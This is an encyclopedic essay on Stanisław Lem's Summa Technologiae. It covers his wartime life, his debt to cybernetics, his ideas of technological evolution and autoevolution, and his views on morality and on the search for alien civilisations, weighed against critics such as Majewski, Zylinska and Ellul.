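# Stanisław Lem on technological evolution and the self-redesign of humanity

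## Lem, cybernetics and Summa Technologiae

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer, known abroad mostly for the novel *Solaris* (1961), who also wrote long works of theory. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he argued that technology develops much as species do, in a direction nobody planned, and that humanity would one day redesign its own body and mind. He called the first process technoevolution and the second autoevolution. Both ideas draw heavily on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Lem learned it in the late 1940s in Poland, where official philosophers condemned it until 1956.

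### A doctor without a diploma

Lem grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine, in a family of assimilated Jews. His father was a well-off throat specialist. Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, describes the war years. Lem had just left school when Poland fell. He passed the polytechnic's entrance examination, but the city was now under Soviet rule and the polytechnic rejected him for his bourgeois origins. He reluctantly studied medicine instead to stay out of the Red Army. After the Germans arrived in 1941, he worked as a mechanic's helper and welder in a German firm's garages, passed materials to the Polish underground and hid a Jewish friend. In 1943 he had to go into hiding himself, and he wrote his first novel during that time. The family moved to Kraków in 1946 because they would not take Soviet passports.

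In Kraków Lem completed the medical course but skipped the final examinations, because a diploma would have made him an army doctor, and he never qualified. Until 1950 he worked as a junior assistant in the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar on the study of science, and he later described meeting Choynowski as a turning point in his intellectual life. Choynowski had obtained books for Polish scholars by writing to research institutions in the United States and Canada. Lem, who did not yet read English, worked through Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Claude Shannon's theory of information at night with a dictionary. He also wrote surveys of foreign scientific journals for the magazine *Życie Nauki* ("The Life of Science"). In one of them he anonymously attacked the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics with Stalin's backing. According to Okołowski,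 the attack helped to get the magazine closed down in Kraków.

### What a thermostat does

Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics with his 1948 book and named it after the Greek word for helmsman. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) traces the field to wartime work on aiming guns at aircraft. Wiener's circle of mathematicians, engineers and doctors noticed that the same formulas described certain processes in calculating machines and in the human nervous system.

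Central heating illustrates most of what Lem took from cybernetics. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. The boiler's effect on the room therefore controls the boiler, and this loop is called feedback. The feedback is negative because it counteracts change. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that a warm room turned the boiler up, the feedback would be positive and the room would heat until something broke. The thermostat is a regulator, a device that keeps a system within set limits by reacting to its state. The steady warmth indoors while the weather outside changes is called homeostasis.

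Delay matters too. If the thermometer is at the far end of the house, where the heat arrives half an hour late, the boiler will run too long and then stay off too long. The temperature will swing up and down even though every part is working as it should.

Lem applies these words to much larger things than houses. He lists the regulated body temperature of warm-blooded animals alongside skeletons, wings, fangs and shells as products of homeostasis in living creatures. He sees technology as a continuation of these, calling it "an artificial extension of the innate tendency possessed by all living beings" to master their surroundings, or at least not to give in to them. In his view, customs and norms are also regulators, and rapid change weakens them because the old have little to teach the young once each generation's life no longer repeats the last. He describes the Cold War as a loop with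 a great deal of positive feedback and very little negative feedback, swinging between crisis and détente.

Anyone can read a thermostat's target temperature off its dial, but nobody can point to an equivalent setting for a civilisation. Wiener himself thought the human sciences a very poor testing ground for the new mathematics, partly because people who study a society also change it. Majewski shows that when Polish writers ignored this warning and recast psychology and national history in cybernetic terms, a precise vocabulary turned into vague metaphor. Lem is a far better thinker than they were, but his claim that a civilisation aims at homeostasis is still a comparison that needs support case by case.

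### A forbidden science becomes respectable

For some years Lem could not write openly about cybernetics. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 called it "a reactionary pseudoscience". Majewski quotes Lem's memory of sitting in a Warsaw café, around 1951, before a group of scholars who were to decide on *The Magellanic Cloud*, his novel for teenagers. They accused him of smuggling cybernetics into the book, where he had tried to disguise it under the invented name "mechaneuristics".

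The change came in 1956 with the Thaw, the loosening of political control after Stalin's death. Within a few years cybernetics went from heresy to one of the Soviet bloc's favoured sciences. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared in Polish in 1960. An introduction to the field by W. Ross Ashby, the British cyberneticist who had built a machine that imitated homeostasis, followed in 1961, and a Polish cybernetic society was founded in 1962.

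These dates explain much about the fate of *Dialogi* ("Dialogues"), which Lem published in 1957, before most Polish readers had any way of following it. In eight conversations the credulous Hylas questions the wise Philonous; Lem borrowed both names from the philosopher George Berkeley. They begin with a puzzle about immortality: if someone rebuilt a dead man atom by atom, would the copy be the same man, or only exactly like him? Philonous answers that it would be a different man, even if the original vanished at the instant the copy appeared. Later they discuss whether a man-made network could be conscious, and whether a person could move, brain and all, into such a network, which Philonous takes to be the only kind of immortality open to us. The seventh and longest dialogue is about politics, where the problem of the thermometer at the far end of the house recurs. In a centrally planned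 economy every signal has to travel to the centre and back, so decisions arrive late and the system swings. Philonous compares it to a body that has to control its own heartbeat and breathing by conscious effort. Lem names no country. He ends the book confident that science can design a better society, but in an annex to the second edition of 1972 he admitted that he had put too much faith in cybernetics. An English version did not appear until 2021, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*.

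### What Summa sets out to do

*Summa Technologiae* keeps the vocabulary of *Dialogi* and drops most of the politics. Its title plays on the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas's medieval system of theology. In a comment reproduced in FoAM's *summa technologiae*, Lem dates the writing of the book to 1963 and gives its slogan, to catch up with nature and outrun it. He compares the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. He insists that he wrote about what could happen, not what would.

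Summa Technologiae describes some gadgets, but Lem says at the start that he is not much interested in how particular technologies work. His subject is whatever can be deduced about civilisation from what is known now, however unlikely it is to come about. He defines technologies as means to goals that a society has settled on, within the limits of its knowledge and abilities, then adds "those goals that no one has identified at the outset". This addition is central to much of the book. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone and produced porcelain. The people who discovered atomic energy made the destruction of life on Earth possible without intending to. Lem thinks that as knowledge grows, people achieve more on purpose and less by accident, but the surprises that remain can be close to apocalyptic.

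Lem acknowledges that forecasters do badly. In 1948 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a founder of operational research, expected nuclear weapons to stay in the kiloton range because no target would justify a larger one, but megaton weapons existed by the early 1960s. Lem blames such failures partly on unexpected inventions and partly on the habit of extending the present in a straight line, which led people in the nineteenth century to picture a future full of balloons. Forecasters also want events to reach a clear ending, as in a story. A thinker of the 1930s, told that two hostile blocs would each be able to annihilate the other by 1960, would have predicted total war or total disarmament, but neither happened.

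Lem's remedy is to study the structure of a process without trying to estimate dates or probabilities. His model is a novel by the British writer Olaf Stapledon in which Martian viruses invade the Earth. After centuries of fighting neither side has won, but the viruses have changed so much that they enter the human genotype and produce a new kind of human being. Lem does not care how likely this is. He admires the structure of the story, in which neither victory nor defeat, the two outcomes people were arguing about, applies any longer.

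Lem's method makes him hard to prove wrong, because a claim about what could happen is consistent with almost any outcome. He does not always limit himself to such claims, however. In the second chapter he writes that a civilisation acts as it has to and not as it wants, which is a claim about necessity that the comparison with a climbing guide does not cover. Majewski also objects that Lem relies on grand capitalised words, such as Nature, Reason and Designer, and hardly ever defines them, and that he leaves out nearly everything about how societies would live through the changes he describes. Majewski offers two explanations for this omission: censorship, and Lem's probable belief that the laws of physics limit technology while nothing comparable limits social change. That belief would be strange, since Lem had just written a long dialogue explaining social systems by their feedback loops.

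### Two ideas that are easy to confuse

Technological evolution is the development of technology as a whole. Lem holds that nobody programmed its direction, from simple machines through heat engines to electricity, either before the Industrial Revolution or after it. Engineers carefully design each car, for example, but nobody designed the spread of cars or a way of life arranged around them. Historians can check Lem's claim against the record.

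Autoevolution is a species' deliberate redesign of itself. It would begin when people went beyond changing their tools and surroundings and began changing the human design. Lem introduces it at the very end of the second chapter, where he imagines a human being who, in a thousand or a million years, gives up the "entire animal heritage" of an imperfect and impermanent body for a better design and becomes alien to us. This is a forecast, with no historical record to check it against.

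Lem uses "autoevolution" to mean humanity's redesign of itself, although the word could also describe technology, which he sees as a self-organising system that transforms itself from within. He connects the two ideas by supposing that technology, growing without a plan, will eventually give people the tools to rebuild themselves. But if nobody steers technology, it is not obvious who would steer the redesign of the species, or why that project should escape the unforeseen goals that Lem finds everywhere else.

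Lem came back to these questions in fiction and criticism for some twenty years. The works that matter most here are:

- *Summa Technologiae* (1964).
- *The Invincible* (1964), a novel about a planet where machines have gone on evolving after the death of their makers.
- *Fantastyka i futurologia* ("Science Fiction and Futurology", 1970), a long critical study of the genre.
- The twenty-first voyage of *The Star Diaries* (1971), a satirical story about a planet whose inhabitants can remake their bodies as they please.
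- *Golem XIV* (1973 and 1981), the lectures of an imaginary supercomputer to human listeners. The first parts came out in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude* in 1973, and the separate book in 1981.

### Editions and translations

Wydawnictwo Literackie in Kraków published *Summa* in 1964, 1967 and 1974. Lem revised it during that time, cutting a chapter on art and technology after the first edition.

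Joanna Zylinska, who translated the book into English, says in her introduction that she worked from the fourth edition, of 1974, but also that this edition contains an afterword Lem wrote in 1982. Okołowski and Majewski both list the fourth edition as Lublin, 1984, and Author Wars' *Summa technologiae*, an online bibliographic record, describes the Lublin book as an extended fourth edition based on the one of 1974. The 1974 edition was therefore the third. Zylinska may have counted a 1964 reissue separately, or taken the earlier date from the Lublin volume. In either case, the English text seems to follow the 1974 version, without the afterword, so a sentence in it does not prove what Lem had written in 1964.

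The Russian translation came first, in 1968. Lem had a serious following among Soviet scientists; Okołowski mentions the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and Sergei Korolev, the head of the space programme. The German translation more likely dates from 1976 than from 1974, the year Majewski gives. Both lem.wiki's *Category:Summa Technologiae* and Author Wars give 1976, and Author Wars, which draws on the German National Library, identifies that year's Insel edition as the first printing.

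The University of Minnesota Press published the complete English translation of *Summa Technologiae* only in 2013. By then American writers had been discussing the technological redesign of human beings for about thirty years. Majewski, who compares their work with Lem's at length, finds the similarities significant but accidental.

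## Technological evolution: development without a plan

Lem makes his case in the second chapter of *Summa*, "Two Evolutions", beginning with farming. He remarks that no Einstein of the Stone Age came up with the idea and persuaded others to adopt it. People moved gradually from eating the plants they came across, through a nomadic life that slowly died out, to living in one place. This took so many generations that hardly anything changed within a lifetime, and each generation grew up with a technology that seemed as natural as the sunrise. Other very old techniques also clearly served a purpose but had no individual inventor, and their users explained them by magic. Healers thought a herb worked because of the words they spoke while picking it, and boatbuilders followed a recipe that was also a religious rite.

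Lem thinks this is still partly true. The effects of a great technology on institutions, customs and morals still take longer than a lifetime to appear, so nobody can intend them, and most people are unaware of them. He does not mention that a Neolithic farmer saw no change at all, whereas he himself had seen the arrival of television, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. He and the farmer are alike only in that neither could see where the changes were leading.

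### Causing and steering

Lem then asks a string of questions, the most important of which has two English versions. It is "Who causes whom?" in Zylinska's translation of Lem and "Who controls whom?" in Konior's *Existential Technologies*. The Polish, printed in *Proroctwa Stanisława Lema* ("Stanisław Lem's Prophecies") on the state education platform, is *Kto powoduje kim?* The verb *powodować* means "to cause" when its object is in the accusative, but here the object is in the instrumental, which gives the verb the more bookish sense of directing someone or driving them on. Konior's version is therefore closer. The next sentence supports this, since Lem asks whether technology leads us where it likes, even to ruin, or whether we can make it bend to our aims.

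A line later, Zylinska's translation is better. Lem asks what determines our aims, if not technological thinking. Konior's version, "what else would our intentions be, if not some further technology?", is a stronger claim because it turns the aims themselves into technologies.

Lem asked whether people direct technology and whether technology directs people. Hardly anyone would deny that people cause technology, or that technology has caused a good deal about modern people. But causing something is different from directing it, as rain makes a river rise without steering it. Whether either directs the other is much harder to settle.

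### A ranking of things that act

Lem borrows a chart from *Thinking by Machine* (1956) by Pierre de Latil, a French writer on cybernetics. De Latil ranked "effectors", or anything that can act, by how much about them is free to vary. Lem leaves out some details he finds contentious and adds a top rank of his own.

| Kind of system | What is free to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex tool | Nothing; the design fixes the action | Hammer, adding machine |
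| Tool linked to its surroundings, without feedback | Only whether it goes off | Automatic fire detector |
| Self-regulator | The action, in pursuit of a fixed goal | Governor of a steam engine |
| Machine with a changeable goal | The goal, which someone sets from outside | Electronic computer |
| Self-programming system | Its own programme | Animals and people |
| Self-transforming system | Its own organisation | A species undergoing biological evolution |
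| System that also chooses its material | What it consists of | Technological evolution, according to Lem |
| Lem's addition | Materials that do not yet exist anywhere | None so far |

De Latil's example of a system that chooses its material was the spontaneous creation of matter in the astronomer Fred Hoyle's theory of the universe. Lem finds technological evolution a far less hypothetical example. Like a species, it programmes itself from within and can transform itself completely, but it can use anything the universe contains, whereas a species has to work with the chemistry it inherited. Stars never produce typewriters, although no law of physics rules typewriters out, and Lem supposes that some particles and states of matter are likewise possible but do not exist. A civilisation might one day make these "off-catalog" parts.

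Lem uses "freedom" in the engineering sense, in which a system has more freedom when more about it can vary. This doesn't imply choice, so a system near the top of the table could simply drift. His high ranking of technological evolution applies to people and their technology together, not to machines alone. A hammer in a drawer has no freedom, and Lem himself says that technological evolution is complete only when mankind is included. The ranking therefore doesn't show which of the two directs the process.

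### The life story of a species and of a machine

For the next page or two, Lem describes biological and technological evolution together, in what reads like the history of a biological species. The species appears unnoticed and looks much like its relatives. The first specimens are small and primitive and barely survive among better-adapted rivals. Then the surroundings change a little, and the newcomer spreads and splits into many varieties, which biologists call radiation. It dominates a whole era. When its position weakens, the main line grows to enormous size while side branches specialise in out-of-the-way places, where a few descendants may survive long after the giants have gone. Lem then apologises for the pompous style and explains that he had to be vague to cover both evolutions at once.

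In Lem's examples, the first car was a coach with the shaft cut off, the aeroplane copied the kite, and the radio copied the telephone. The early versions were poor. Motor vehicles were slower than horses, and the first radio broadcasts sounded worse than a tinny gramophone, just as the first birds fluttered more than they flew. Once the car had replaced the stagecoach, it gave rise to the bus, the bulldozer, the tank and dozens of other vehicles. When the helicopter threatened the aeroplane over short distances, designers built aeroplanes that could take off vertically, much as prey adapts to a predator. To compete with television, radio sets split into pocket models and high-fidelity equipment, and cinemas enlarged their screens until they almost surrounded the audience. The last steam freight engines and the zeppelins of the 1930s were enormous. Lem guesses that when hovercraft have replaced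 the car, its last descendant will be a small petrol lawnmower.

Hovercraft did not replace cars, but that does little to weaken the pattern. Lem's comparison of zeppelins with brontosaurus is more of a problem. He treats growing huge as though it were a last defence against extinction, and he places brontosaurus in the Cretaceous. It lived in the Jurassic, some eighty million years before the great dinosaurs died out, and palaeontologists have dropped the idea that lineages grow larger before they die out. A plainer explanation for the size of zeppelins and locomotives is that a bigger airship or engine carries more for its cost, and the owners were trying to hold off rivals.

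Lem's analogy with evolution is more convincing for fashion. A car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive needs a tunnel through the cabin for the drive shaft, but its tail fins, chrome and window shapes are matters of taste. Lem likens these to the peacock's plumage and the cock's comb, which do not help the animal survive and became fixed because mates preferred them. He also compares the aircraft-like streamlining of the fountain pens and typewriters of his day to mimicry. He admits that this parallel is weaker, since a harmless insect gains protection by resembling a dangerous one and a streamlined pen gains no such benefit. It is also usually impossible to tell how far the designer imposed a shape and how far the buyer demanded it, because each responds to the other.

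Lem explains all these parallels by regarding the biosphere and the whole of human technical activity as self-organising systems with similar laws. In his view, both increase their capacity for homeostasis and tend toward an "ultrastable" equilibrium. Ashby called a system ultrastable if it rearranges itself until it finds a new stable state when a disturbance pushes it past its limits. The examples are too weak to support this conclusion, because empires and dance fashions also start small, peak and decline, and we don't infer a shared law from that.

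### Where the two evolutions part

People set technological evolution going, whereas biological evolution had to start by itself, and Lem discusses at length how it could have. Amino acids could form easily enough in an ancient ocean under electrical discharges. But enzymes, the proteins that control a cell's chemistry, are so specialised that chance would not have produced the right ones, he says, even if the whole Earth had been an ocean of protein solution with five times its present radius. If life arose by such an unlikely accident, engineers would have no hope of ever building anything as complex. Lem denies that it did. We know only very simple systems, such as our machines, and extremely complex ones, such as living things, but he thinks matter regularly settles into organised, stable arrangements in between. Life would then be one typical case among many, a view he calls "cosmic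 panevolutionism". He offers no mechanism for it, although his hope of catching up with nature depends on it.

Biological evolution also differs from technological evolution in its methods. Each change has to serve the present need, and evolution cannot stop a faulty design and start again from new principles, as an engineer can. Zylinska, in *Evolution is not all that*, stresses how little Lem romanticises this process. She contrasts him with the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who credited life with a creative impetus of its own, and describes Lem's evolution as something that "just happened". Yet Lem is plainly amazed that such a short-sighted process produced, billions of years ago, the cell that has since served as the building block of everything from trilobites to crocodiles.

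Human engineers can use metals, gases and any temperature they like, while evolution had only lukewarm water and a few elements, but they have used these resources to make specialized tools. The pliers, the drill and the hammer each copy one movement of the hand, and none can do what the whole hand does. People also abandon one technology for the next, while evolution has had to get everything it could out of the materials it started with.

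Evolution also has no theory. For most of history, inventors had none either, or had a false one. Scholars, for example, explained the failure of pumps to raise water more than ten metres by nature's horror of a vacuum. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. According to Lem, German engineers in the Second World War found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing model after model in a wind tunnel because they had no formula for it. He thinks patience and flashes of intuition have, in principle, taken people about as far as they can, and that further progress requires theory. Edison could build a dynamo by trial and error, but an atomic reactor cannot be built that way.

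The last difference is moral. Lem calls biological evolution an amoral process "beyond all doubt" but writes that we cannot say this of technological evolution. A few pages later he writes of "amoral technology" supplying alternatives from which people choose. The two remarks are compatible if the tools are amoral but the process, which includes the people who choose, is not.

### How far the comparison holds

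Lem explains at the start of his third chapter that he used biology because biological evolution is the only process we can observe that has improved the regulation of very complex systems, and it has done so without human interference. That justifies studying it, but there are good reasons to doubt that it also explains the history of technology.

Technology can develop without an overall plan even though engineers choose on purpose. Darwin described breeders who kept their best animals and over generations transformed the breed without meaning to, a process he called unconscious selection. Lem describes the practical inventor in a similar way. The inventor can see a short stretch of road ahead and learns from each failed experiment which way not to go, so he zigzags in a definite direction without knowing the destination.

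Foresight also creates a more serious difference between technological and biological evolution. In nature, every intermediate form has to survive on its own merits, but an army or a wealthy enthusiast can support a bad machine for decades because of what it may become. The early aeroplanes Lem cites could barely lift themselves off the ground, and would not have lasted long if they had had to be useful.

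Lem himself raises another objection in a note to the second chapter. He suggests that a family tree of technology would resemble the tree of life, with a single trunk and an ever denser crown, except that branches of technology can interbreed, as established species cannot. Cybernetics crosses with medicine, for example, and mathematics with biology. The number of new technologies therefore depends on all the existing ones, and Lem offers this as the reason why technological evolution keeps accelerating and takes turns that nobody can predict. He overstates the contrast a little, since plants often hybridise and bacteria exchange genes. But if he is right, the comparison with biological evolution fails on pace and direction, the points a forecaster most needs.

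Lem's account has another gap, which he does not mention. Darwin's theory explains evolution through a mechanism in which offspring inherit variations and some variations lead to more offspring than others. Lem compares life stories, but in this chapter he never says what one machine passes on to the next. It could be the drawings, the finished machine that a competitor takes apart, or what the engineers remember, and each would evolve differently.

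Majewski grants that the analogy is vague but values what it achieved. In the early 1960s most people took for granted the distinctions between the natural and the artificial and between discovery and invention, and Lem rejected both by treating the two evolutions together. Majewski also insists that Lem was not reviving Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who saw evolution as progress in nature and society alike, and that Lem's evolutionary metaphors have nothing to do with progress. This goes slightly too far. Lem does say that self-organising systems show "progress", in quotation marks, and he defines it as an increase in homeostatic capability, which gives him a measure of better and worse even if nobody is aiming at it.

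Wittenberg (2013) gives the most sympathetic reading in *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, agreeing that Lem never decides how technology and biology are related but arguing that this indecision is a strength of the book, possibly its philosophical essence. *Summa* seems to contain several voices that disagree about how to study technological evolution and what follows from it. Some of them joke and tell anecdotes, which undercuts the passages where Lem takes his biological comparisons too seriously. The prose ranges from something close to a doctrine that biology explains society to the sardonic tone of the storytellers in Lem's fiction.

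This reading fits the text well. The page that seems to be about a species but turns out to be about machines as well is a storyteller's trick, and so is the lawnmower. As a defence of the argument, however, the reading is only partly successful. A reader can enjoy several attitudes to an analogy at once, but anyone who wants to know whether people could steer technology needs to know whether it is a process like natural selection, which no animal ever controlled.

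### Why the take-off happened in the West

If technology grows by itself, it should have taken off in many places. Chinese inventors had gunpowder and paper, Arab scholars developed mathematics, and Delhi has a sixteen-hundred-year-old iron pillar that has never corroded, but none of this set off rapid progress. Lem first considers war as the cause of such progress and rejects it. War speeds technology up, but nobody could trace the physics of Galileo or Einstein to a military need. Spending has limits too. The Americans were spending twenty billion dollars to reach the Moon around 1969, and Lem points out that ten times the money would not have got them there in six months.

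He then takes up an answer by the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, from *Race and History* (1952). In a lump of heavy metal, a neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Below a critical rate of multiplication the process dies out, and above it there is a chain reaction. Lévi-Strauss argues that inventions work similarly, because each makes others possible, and when enough of them come together in the right order, discovery becomes self-sustaining. Whether a society reaches that point is luck, just as a player who rolls dice for long enough will eventually throw a run of sixes. Lévi-Strauss wanted to show that the West was not a higher civilisation, only a lucky one. It also follows that without the West, the East would have reached the same point sooner or later.

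Lem admires the simplicity of this but thinks it leaves out society. He proposes treating a culture's rules about family, rank and ritual as a feedback system that keeps itself stable, ignoring what they mean to the people who follow them. Some of these systems suppress new ideas, while others leave them a little room. A take-off therefore happens only if the slow succession of social structures produces a tolerant one and individuals with a taste for experiment appear while it lasts. Otherwise, a civilisation may stay Neolithic for good. Lem's example is feudalism, which was surprisingly similar in Europe and Japan, yet Europeans destroyed it with new technology and replaced it with industrial capitalism. He attributes this to small differences between the two systems but names none of them, so the example illustrates his correction but doesn't support it.

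In a long note, Lem explains why he distrusts chance as an explanation. A visitor from Mars watching our roads would see that a steady percentage of cars never arrive and would take this for a law of statistics, although one driver had turned back for a forgotten briefcase and another because the engine was overheating. The Martian might recommend wider roads, which would help, but knowing about the briefcase would help more. Lem calls Lévi-Strauss's model "erroneous if we take it literally" for the same reason, since what it treats as luck probably has causes that a better science of social structures could find. He does accept its point that a culture's chances improve with the number and variety of other cultures it deals with, as happened among Europe's crowded neighbours.

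### The argument that nobody programmed the direction

Lem never sets this argument out in steps, but it can be assembled from the first two chapters:

1. The most important effects of a technology appear after the people who introduced it are dead, so they cannot have intended them.
2. Even when people get what they aimed for, they also bring about things that nobody aimed for.
3. Makers and buyers react to one another in loops, so the direction has no single source.
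4. Nobody drew up the order in which the main technologies came, or the matching passage in science from rigid causes to probabilities and from simple systems to complex ones.
5. Taken singly, each step looks like a stroke of luck. Taken together, the steps look like what one would expect of any civilisation that got going at all.

He concludes that technology has a direction and that nobody set it.

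The steps about delayed and unintended effects are hard to dispute, but the historical claim needs a limit, and Lem is inconsistent about where it lies. He extends the claim past the Industrial Revolution without naming an end, but elsewhere he says only that civilisation was no part of anyone's plan "at least until the end of the nineteenth century". In the twentieth century, governments did plan some technological development. The American government decided to go to the Moon, and the Polish government drew up plans for entire industries. Lem's best reply is in his remark about the Moon budget. A government can speed up a technology that is nearly within reach, but it cannot buy one that is not, and it plans the rocket or the steelworks without planning how living with them will change people.

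The claim that the whole course is typical is hard to reconcile with the chapter's account of the West, because technology is unlikely to take off if two independent sequences must cross first. Both claims can be true if Lem means that the start is uncertain but the order of what follows is not. A later passage from *Summa*, which lem.pl's *Votum separatum* reproduces, suggests this reading: no one could have reached the atomic age without first going through the ages of coal and electricity, though a different environment would have required a different sequence of discoveries. Each step thus depended on existing technology and on the planet, and engineers could not choose to skip steps.

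### Lem, Ellul and Stiegler

Lem's view resembles technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Technological determinism is usually associated with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. By "technique" Ellul meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices as much as in factories. He argued that technique had become autonomous because once someone can show which method works best, everyone adopts it, and there is nothing left to choose.

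Lem agrees with much of this, and his remark that a civilisation acts as it has to could be Ellul's. He departs from determinism on the take-off, where he thinks the structure of society decides whether technological development starts at all. Ellul thinks modern technique breaks with everything earlier and takes away people's freedom, whereas Lem thinks it continues what living things have always done to protect themselves. In Lem's view, those who condemn it tacitly assume that history could have taken another course, when it could not. He writes in the first chapter that "the only way to deal with technology is with another technology", which Ellul would have read as a description of how people are trapped.

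Zylinska, in her introduction to *Summa*, compares Lem with a later French philosopher, Bernard Stiegler. Stiegler holds that human beings and their tools came into existence together. A paw became a hand by handling things, so there were never human beings without technology who could decide how to use it. Stiegler could therefore reject the question of who steers whom, because it assumes that people and technology are separate. Lem does not go that far. He distinguishes people, whose bodies and needs he thinks have hardly changed since the pharaohs, from the devices they make. When he says that technology shapes people, he means that it affects creatures who already exist.

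### What it would take to choose a path

Lem asks whether a civilisation could ever deliberately change course, as a sensible person can change jobs and, to some extent, habits. He thinks that at present it cannot. One reason to develop cybernetics, for instance, is that science is approaching the information barrier, the point at which it produces more to investigate than all available scientists can handle. We will therefore build cybernetic machines out of necessity, whether or not we want them.

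Lem thinks society can be free only if it stops depending on the technologies that meet its elementary needs. Food, clothing, transport, health care and the distribution of goods would have to become as unnoticeable as air, the only thing people have ever had in excess. He has no doubt that this is possible, but it is only a precondition, because a civilisation that no longer has to struggle for these things still has to decide what to do instead.

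Lem rejects all the suggestions he considers. A paradise of consumption, where every whim comes true at once, would lead to stagnation. A civilisation of creative work sounds better, but people are doing all they can to hand work over to machines, and there is no evidence that machines will only ever take the uncreative part. He also rejects halting automation to keep people busy, which he calls a peculiar use of freedom after centuries of fighting for it.

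Lem then calls his own questions naive because they assume that freedom arrives once and completely. Each time people escape one necessity, they reach a new set of options that is also limited, and what felt like freedom yesterday becomes the ordinary state of things. He considers the opposite worry, that machines will take over everything and leave people with nothing to do, equally false. He accepts that the fear of unemployment in capitalist countries is justified, but in the long run he expects automation to open up possibilities we can only faintly imagine, perhaps as great a change as the one from apes to human beings. This is only a prediction, and he gives no reason why the new possibilities should be open to people and not only to the machines.

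Lem also does not say which of a civilisation's governments, firms and rival blocs would choose its path, or what would happen to those who disagreed. A person changing careers can decide alone. Frelik (2013), in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae as Impossible Utopia*, agrees with Majewski that the book leaves out society and considers all of it severely compromised as a result. That judgement is fair here, but too harsh on the pages about feudalism and the take-off, where the social setting is decisive.

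### Technology and the morality that judges it

Many of Lem's contemporaries condemned technology. He reports their complaints that atomic energy came too early, space travel consumed money that the poor needed, medicine cut the death rate without cutting the birth rate, and the mass media produced cultural junk. He declines to argue with them point by point, partly because they want contradictory things, such as a culture that is both for the few and for everyone, or an energy that can move mountains without harming a fly.

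Lem says that the common view, in which technology only supplies the means and people deserve the credit or blame for using them, will do only as a brief introduction. He argues that it breaks down in the long term because "technology constructs us and our views, including our views on morality". Readers often take the common view for his own position, although he qualifies it as soon as he states it. Rothfork, in *Lem*, an essay on the novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, says that Lem's non-fiction tries to define technology as morally neutral.

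Lem uses killing to argue that moral judgements depend first of all on whether an act can be undone. If doctors could resurrect the dead, he says, killing would still be wrong but would no longer be a crime, like slapping someone in anger. A technical change would have altered a moral rule that everyone had considered unshakeable. He infers that no morality holds for all times. We are close to the Sumerians, he says, but the morals of the far older people of the Levallois culture would terrify us. He argues that there is no standpoint outside history from which to judge moralities, just as physics has no absolute frame of reference.

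Lem's resurrection example proves less than he wants. If the dead could be resurrected, people would punish killing less because it would do less harm. The principle that serious and irreversible harm is worse would stay the same, and only the facts would change. His comparison with physics has a similar flaw. Relativity does away with the absolute frame, but it also supplies exact rules for translating one observer's measurements into another's, and some quantities are the same for all observers. Someone who believed in a few lasting moral principles could use the comparison just as well. Neither objection refutes Lem's weaker claim that technology can reverse particular moral rules without anyone having argued against them.

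Lem took the subject further in a 1967 essay, "The Ethics of Technology and the Technology of Ethics", where he describes morality as a form of "applied technosocial control". According to Kobiela's *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (2022), Lem gave "technology of ethics" two meanings, one of which was an empirically based search for technical means of formally modelling ethical phenomena.

Konior applies this argument to the philosopher William MacAskill, who urges people in *What We Owe the Future* to act now for the good of generations in the very distant future. Konior objects that nobody can foresee the morality of those generations, and that even good intentions go astray much sooner. The example, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, is the Protestants who saved money out of contempt for luxury and so helped to create consumer capitalism. The objection only partly succeeds against MacAskill,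 because one need not know what people will value to suppose that they would rather not starve. It is stronger against anyone who hopes to settle in advance what a good use of some future technology would be.

Lem does not think the drift of morals excuses people from responsibility. In a later passage of *Summa* that Konior translates, he writes that scholars cannot make discoveries and then distance themselves from the applications. Evolution was not responsible for its victims, but someone who understands what a decision will lead to, and has the power to make it, is responsible for it.

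## Self-destruction and the information barrier: what can stop a civilisation

If nobody steers technology, one way to find out where it leads is to look for civilisations that have developed it further. Lem compares humanity to a young Robinson Crusoe, who could learn something about his own mortality from the fish and plants on his island but would learn far more from the lights of a passing ship. In the third chapter of *Summa*, he looks for signs of other civilisations. Nobody had seen any, and most of the chapter is about what their absence might mean for us.

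### Why astronomers expected neighbours

In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues at Green Bank pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and listened for any regularity that might be a message. They heard only the noise of the galaxy. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky, from whom Lem took most of his astronomy, suggested looking instead for "miracles", his word for anything in the sky that, like a motorway, nature could not have produced. A civilisation might make miracles without trying to contact anyone, just as a large city glows without meaning to send a signal. The physicist Freeman Dyson, for example, thought that a growing civilisation would take its large planets apart and build a shell around its star to catch all the light.

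Nearly all of Lem's authorities were certain that any civilisation that lasted would undertake such engineering. Lem reports that if the Earth's energy production grows by a third of one per cent a year, it will be ten billion times larger in 2,500 years. It would actually be only about 4,000 times larger. A ten-billion-fold increase would require growth of nearly one per cent a year, but energy use in the 1960s was growing faster than that, so the error does little to weaken the argument.

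Ronald Bracewell and the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner separately estimated how far away the nearest civilisation should be. They assumed that one star in 150 has planets, which gives about a billion planetary systems in our galaxy. If each eventually produced a civilisation, and each civilisation lasted as long as its sun, the nearest would be less than ten light-years away. Drake's telescope could have picked up a transmitter like ours at that distance.

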